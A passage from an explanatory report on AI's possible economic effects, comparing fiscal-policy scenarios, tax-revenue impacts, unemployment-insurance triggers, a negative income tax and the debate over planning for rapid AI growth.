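Relative pay may be the most practical of these indicators, because statisticians already publish wages by occupation and the scenarios differ so much on it. But if pay is slow to fall, the losses would shift into unemployment, so relative pay and unemployment need to be tracked together. Soto and colleagues would also look for a widening productivity gap between industries that are more and less exposed to AI.

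The share of work done with AI would distinguish the scenarios earliest, but no agency measures it. The Census Bureau counts the firms that use AI but doesn't measure how much they use it. A survey that did would be worth having soon. If AI were doing only 2 percent of the economy's work at the start of 2028, the extreme scenario would be about a year behind schedule, which would halve its effect on GDP in 2030.

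## What does the choice of scenario change for policy?

The data may not show which scenario is under way until 2028 or later, and governments often need years to agree on a programme and build it. They therefore have to make some decisions before they know how far AI will advance.

For these decisions, the growth rate often matters less than who gains and who loses work. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) works through four scenarios for the American federal budget over 30 years, without giving probabilities. All four add AI's effects to projections from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes economic forecasts for Congress and was once run by Elmendorf. Each row of the table lists the policies to consider in addition to those in the rows above.

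| Scenario | Extra TFP growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Policies to consider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | Letting benefits and public services keep pace with GDP |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | More progressive taxes, wider benefits, free services |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2 percent | The richest fifth | Longer unemployment insurance, wage insurance, retraining |
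| Capital wins | 1 point | 6 percent | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | Public jobs, basic income, higher taxes on capital, public ownership of businesses |

Growth is the same in the first three scenarios, so a finance minister who knew only the growth forecast couldn't choose between their policies.

Dynan and colleagues leave out the possibility that AI has only small effects, because it would raise no significant new budget questions. The modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues comes close to that possibility. In it, cognitive employment falls by half a percent, which existing unemployment insurance and some retraining could handle.

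Retraining has a mixed record, but Dynan and colleagues cite evidence of large and lasting pay gains from programmes that screen applicants and train them for jobs local employers are trying to fill. As a share of GDP, the United States spends less than a fifth of the rich-country average on training and job services. Retraining would also help in the extreme scenario, where pay outside cognitive work rises by a third, but only if colleges and employers could train millions of people within a few years.

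Even the fourth scenario is slow compared with the extreme one. In the fourth, GDP is about 35 percent above the baseline after 30 years, whereas in the extreme scenario it is 32 percent above by 2030. Unemployment rises by 2 percentage points over three decades in the fourth scenario, compared with 8 points in three and a half years. A policy that suits the fourth scenario could therefore come far too late in the extreme one.

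### Why a falling labour share strains budgets

Governments tax wages more heavily than income from capital, so revenue grows more slowly than GDP when income moves from workers to owners of capital. The table illustrates this with simple tax rates of 25 percent on labour income and 15 percent on capital income. It uses the results from Korinek and colleagues for the extreme scenario and for their variant in which AI is less capable, capital is scarce and displaced workers struggle to find jobs. GDP without AI is set to 100.

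| | No AI | Extreme | Scarce-capital variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 132.4 | 107.2 |
| Labour income | 60 | 59.8 | 55.7 |
| Capital income | 40 | 72.6 | 51.5 |
| Tax revenue | 21.0 | 25.8 | 21.7 |
| Revenue as a share of GDP | 21.0 percent | 19.5 percent | 20.2 percent |
| Cost of restoring cognitive workers' income | – | 11.6 | 6.0 |

Revenue rises in both scenarios, but the increase would cover only about 40 percent of the compensation in the extreme scenario and about 10 percent in the variant. Programmes that depend on payroll taxes have a further problem, because total wages barely change in the extreme scenario while health care costs tend to rise with GDP.

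Dynan and colleagues estimate how lightly the American tax system would treat AI's profits. New investments that earn just enough to be worth making face a tax rate of about 10 percent. Income from existing assets and from unusually high profits faces corporate tax of 21 percent and then an effective capital gains tax of about 9 percent, which together come to

1 − (1 − 0.21) × (1 − 0.09) ≈ 0.28

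They assume that half of AI's profits come from each source, which gives a tax rate of 19 percent, and lower this to 15 percent to allow for evasion. The average federal tax rate on the richest fifth of households is 25.9 percent.

This difference has a large effect on public debt. The CBO expects federal debt to rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 30 years. The "capital wins" scenario has twice as much extra growth as "inequality rises", yet each lowers the final figure by 49 percentage points. If the government taxed the extra income in the "capital wins" scenario at 25.9 percent, the reduction would be 94 points.

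Even these reductions may be overstated. When everyone gains, debt falls by 39 points, 30 of them because government spending grows more slowly than GDP. For example, the pensions of people who have already retired rise only with prices. Congress has usually kept most other spending roughly stable relative to GDP, and if it did so again, much of the reduction would disappear.

Higher taxes on capital would raise more money, but they would also discourage investment and could drive capital abroad. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect the best tax to change as AI advances. While people are still the main consumers, a consumption tax can replace lost revenue from wage taxes, because owners of capital pay it when they spend their profits. Later, AI systems might use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption. A consumption tax would not cover those resources, so governments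 would have to tax capital more directly.

Another option is for the public to own part of the capital. Trammell and Ho point out that people with few savings would have no way to support themselves if they lost their jobs for good. A public fund could hold shares on their behalf, and companies would find it harder to avoid paying a shareholder than to avoid taxes. But a fund that borrows to buy shares risks public money on the stock market. A public fund might also miss early gains, since 19 percent of American corporate capital is in companies that aren't publicly traded, up from 8 percent in 2000.

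### What official forecasters assume

The CBO's baseline includes only a small effect from AI. According to Dynan and colleagues, the agency expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth in private business outside farming over the coming decade. That is close to Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 and well below most of the other moderate estimates. CBO (2026) projects GDP growth of 1.8 percent a year for 2027 and 2028, with AI as one of several factors supporting growth. In later years, it expects wider use of AI to raise productivity growth but an ageing population to hold growth back.

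The CBO has also published alternative long-term paths, including one with 0.5 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year. Dynan and colleagues built their own scenarios from that path, which is still far milder than the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026) reports that the White House assumes growth of 3 percent a year, where others assume 2 percent, and that AI seems to be a significant reason. The extra point would make the economy 10 percent larger after ten years. Along with higher tariffs and lower interest rates, the faster growth allows the administration to project that the deficit will halve over the decade instead of doubling.

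Basing spending plans on a forecast of rapid AI growth is risky, because the government can commit the money before the growth arrives. It would be safer to use a cautious baseline to limit spending plans and a separate rapid-growth scenario to identify what to prepare for.

Rapid scenarios have come up at central banks mainly through guests and individual economists, such as those behind the Dallas Fed chart. In slides for a Bank of England event, Korinek argued that interest rates are a blunt tool when AI destroys jobs in particular sectors, and that governments should respond with taxes and spending. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* mentions a workshop with the Bank of Korea planned for July, shortly after South Korea's prime minister had proposed linking a basic income to taxes on AI wealth. It also describes a scenario exercise with the Peterson Institute for International Economics, set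 in 2030, in which growth has nearly doubled but underemployment has risen from 8 to 14 percent. Participating policymakers predicted unrest and thought retraining wouldn't be enough.

### What economists and the public prefer

Economists prefer retraining to broader measures. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 71.8 percent of economists supported retraining for unemployed people who had left jobs at high risk of automation. Only 37.4 percent supported a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, and 13.7 percent supported a job guarantee. More of the public supported both, with 47.9 percent for a basic income and 57.1 percent for a job guarantee.

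The economists' forecasts help to explain their preferences. If AI progress is rapid, they expect retraining to raise labour force participation by 1 percentage point in 2030 and GDP growth by 0.2 points, and a basic income to lower participation by 2 points. But they expect rapid progress to leave participation at 59.1 percent in 2030, 3.5 points below its 2025 level, so retraining would offset less than a third of the fall. They gave retraining only a 10 percent chance of becoming law.

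The other three proposals were modernised unemployment insurance, a tax on computing power and a "Manhattan Project" for AI. The last would spend about $120 billion a year on AI research and infrastructure, and economists expected it to raise growth as much as retraining would. Almost 46 percent of economists opposed the computing tax.

The public's support for guaranteed jobs probably reflects more than a wish for income. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey that asked 12,000 Americans about a future in which robots do almost every job better and more cheaply than people. Two-thirds thought it would be mostly bad, because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. Asked how people should get an income then, 39 percent chose a public jobs programme and 31 percent a basic income. Economists who judge a job guarantee by its effect on GDP may leave out the benefit its supporters care about most.

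### A worked case: unemployment insurance that extends itself

Unemployment insurance in the United States generally replaces about half of a worker's former pay, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. A federal programme from 1970 extends these benefits when a state's unemployment is high. In its June framework for economic policy, Anthropic (2026) notes that the extensions can come late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency ones. Anthropic proposes an extension that starts automatically and applies in every state.

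For example, suppose the law added 13 weeks of benefits when national unemployment passed 6 percent, another 13 at 8 percent and another 13 at 10 percent. Unemployment in 2030 is 3.9 percent in the modest scenario and 4.6 percent in the substantial one, so the rule would add no weeks and cost almost nothing. In the extreme scenario it is 11.9 percent, so all three extensions would apply and people could claim for 65 weeks.

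About 14 million more people would be unemployed in the extreme scenario than without AI. Paying each of them $500 a week in benefits for a year would cost about $360 billion, or 0.8 percent of GDP. That is affordable, but it equals only about a tenth of the income cognitive workers would lose. Much of that loss comes from lower pay, which unemployment insurance doesn't cover, and the benefits would replace only part of a lost salary.

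The rule could also discourage people from changing occupation. Anthropic cites studies which found that longer benefits did little to discourage job search during the Great Recession and the pandemic, when jobs were scarce. But in the extreme scenario, builders and care homes are badly short of staff while office workers are unemployed, so a long wait for another office job would do more harm. As a remedy, Dynan and colleagues mention making the extra weeks conditional on training or a similar step towards new work.

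Wage insurance avoids much of this problem because it pays people only after they take a new job. Until 2022, a federal programme offered it to workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to imports. The programme paid half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years. Before caps, someone who went from $90,000 to $60,000 would get $15,000 a year. Karger and colleagues cite a study that found the programme shortened unemployment by about four months on average and raised total earnings by over $18,000. Anthropic notes that results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

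The choice of trigger matters as much as the benefit. Anthropic's framework has three tiers, which depend mainly on unemployment:

- **About 5 percent:** retraining grants, wage insurance, easier entry to licensed occupations, tax credits for firms that move staff to new roles, and investment accounts for everyone.
- **About 10 percent:** longer unemployment insurance, help for the hardest-hit industries, and payments to people whose benefits have run out.
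- **Above historical peaks:** lasting income support and new taxes to pay for it, possibly with a basic income or a public wealth fund.

By this measure, even the extreme scenario would probably stay in the second tier, because its unemployment rate is below those of the 1930s, which exceeded 14 percent every year from 1931 to 1940. But labour's share of income falls by 15 percentage points in this scenario, a problem that the third tier's taxes are meant to address.

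The unemployment rate also leaves out people who stop looking for work. If AI progress is rapid, the economists in the survey expect unemployment of only about 6 percent, even though they expect participation to fall sharply. Anthropic accepts that governments should also watch participation, wages and labour's share of income. Dynan and colleagues suggest giving each policy a trigger that matches its purpose. High unemployment could trigger help for displaced workers, and a high capital share of income could trigger public purchases of company shares.

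### The costs of being wrong

If governments prepare for an upheaval that doesn't come, the harm depends largely on which policies they adopted. Faster computer systems for unemployment offices would be useful in any recession. A basic income would be a much more expensive mistake. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion annually, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. Higher taxes on capital would slow investment even if AI's profits never appeared. Tax credits for keeping staff could prop up unproductive firms.

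Being unprepared for an economic upheaval can do people lasting harm. Dynan and colleagues cite research on long-serving male workers who lost their jobs, which found that their death rates rose sharply in the following year and were still higher two decades later. A decade after mechanical switches replaced telephone operators, many of the operators had lower-paying work or none. Imports from China eliminated 1.5 to 2 million US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, and much of the policy debate began only after the damage had become entrenched. The extreme scenario would put about seven times as many people out of work as those imports did, in half the time.

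Waiting may also rule out some policies. If AI's gains go mainly to a small group of owners, that group could become powerful enough to block new taxes. Dynan and colleagues therefore consider starting now with a limited programme for displaced workers or modest public purchases of shares, either of which the government could expand later.

That is sensible for programmes with offices and staff, but it does less for policies that need time to build wealth. Anthropic wants the government to extend investment accounts to all working-age adults as early as possible because the accounts grow slowly. An account that starts with $1,000 in early 2027 and earns 7 percent a year would hold about $1,225 in early 2030 and about $7,600 after 30 years. The accounts therefore suit a slow transition much better than a short timeline, unless the government puts in far more money at the start.

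Anthropic warns that some policies for a temporary shock could be harmful in a permanent one because they tie income more closely to employment. For example, a tax credit for keeping staff helps if demand for their work will recover, but otherwise only delays their move to something else.

*Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games in which participants had to manage severe economic disruption from AI. The games produced lists of capabilities and response plans that participants thought governments would need before a crisis. Such games cost very little and can reveal that nobody knows which agency should act first, but they can't show how likely a crisis is.

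### Policies for more than one scenario

Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies in *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute. Google DeepMind launched the institute in September as a platform for essays on AGI. Both authors work at Google DeepMind, where Imas directs research on the economics of AGI. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute's essays don't represent Google's official view.

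They judge each policy on four criteria: whether it gives people agency and democratic power, whether it protects their welfare, whether it would remain useful across different scenarios, and how feasible it is. Judging usefulness across scenarios separately from welfare is helpful, because a basic income might do a great deal for welfare if most jobs vanished but be a poor use of money if few did.

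A Google DeepMind research paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 policies, from mild disruption to a world almost without human work. It recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax, with targeted industrial policy in support. Under a negative income tax, the government pays people whose income is below some level. The payment is

guarantee − withdrawal rate × earnings

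With a guarantee of $15,000 and a withdrawal rate of 50 percent, someone who earns nothing gets $15,000, someone who earns $20,000 gets $5,000, and someone who earns $30,000 or more gets nothing. The policy needs no forecast and no trigger. If AI has little effect, the payments support people who are already poor, and if AI destroys many jobs, payments rise as earnings fall. The policy therefore costs much less than a $15,000 basic income in a moderate scenario, but gives people without earnings the same protection in a rapid one.

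It has weaknesses too. People on low pay keep only half of each extra dollar they earn, which makes work less attractive, and $15,000 replaces only a small part of a lost professional salary. The paper's ratings also call for some caution because they come from an automated evaluation with multiple agents, which can compare many policies consistently but is only as reliable as its assumptions.

Any guaranteed income also needs a rule for how it grows. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that a fixed payment soon becomes irrelevant in a growing economy. At 15 percent annual growth, a $15,000 payment would lose half its value relative to average income in five years. Tying the payment to GDP solves this, but the government then has to raise enough tax each year to fund it.

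### Whom do short-timeline scenarios serve?

Critics of short-timeline scenarios say that they advertise AI companies' products and draw attention away from existing problems. Defenders reply that a government that plans only for a moderate baseline scenario has no plan for a case that many experts consider plausible.

The worry about AI companies' interests is reasonable, because the companies now propose policies as well as publish forecasts. Brookings describes Anthropic as the first leading AI developer to publish an economic policy framework. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company has committed $200 million to research on such policies and $150 million to a fellowship programme. It says it is willing to help pay for the responses it recommends, but it doesn't yet advocate any particular tax for the most severe scenario.

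Anthropic would let the new investment accounts hold shares in AI companies, whereas existing accounts can hold only index funds. This would spread the gains, but it would also give millions of voters a financial reason to oppose strict regulation of those companies. Anthropic also supports government limits on how fast firms displace workers, but only once disruption reaches the second tier, or about 10 percent unemployment. A government might reasonably want to act sooner.

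The scenarios may be more than marketing. A scenario with 18 percent unemployment among office workers is poor advertising, and it gives governments reasons to tax and regulate AI companies. Not everyone who works for these companies predicts a boom. Imas, for example, doubts that double-digit growth is coming soon, yet he helped evaluate policies for AGI.

The objection about present problems is strongest when planning for scenarios takes money or legislators' time away from those problems. Dynan and colleagues cite research which finds that the American tax code already favours investing in machines over employing people. Congress could fix that without believing in AGI, and it would be a mistake to wait for AGI to arrive. But many preparations for a rapid scenario also help with present problems. Better unemployment insurance, measurement of AI use and training for jobs that employers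 need to fill would all be useful even if AI progress stopped tomorrow.

Defenders of early preparation also don't have to believe that an upheaval is likely. Sceptics such as Acemoglu were among those who asked policymakers to start building policies now, in a statement that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published in July. Preparing early is like insuring a house, which people do without expecting a fire. The comparison fails for expensive policies such as an immediate basic income, but it works for plans and triggers that cost little until a government needs them.

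A public forecaster could address both sides' concerns by publishing a rapid scenario next to its baseline, with estimates of tax revenue and spending. Governments could then plan with figures that didn't come from an AI company, and critics could check the assumptions.
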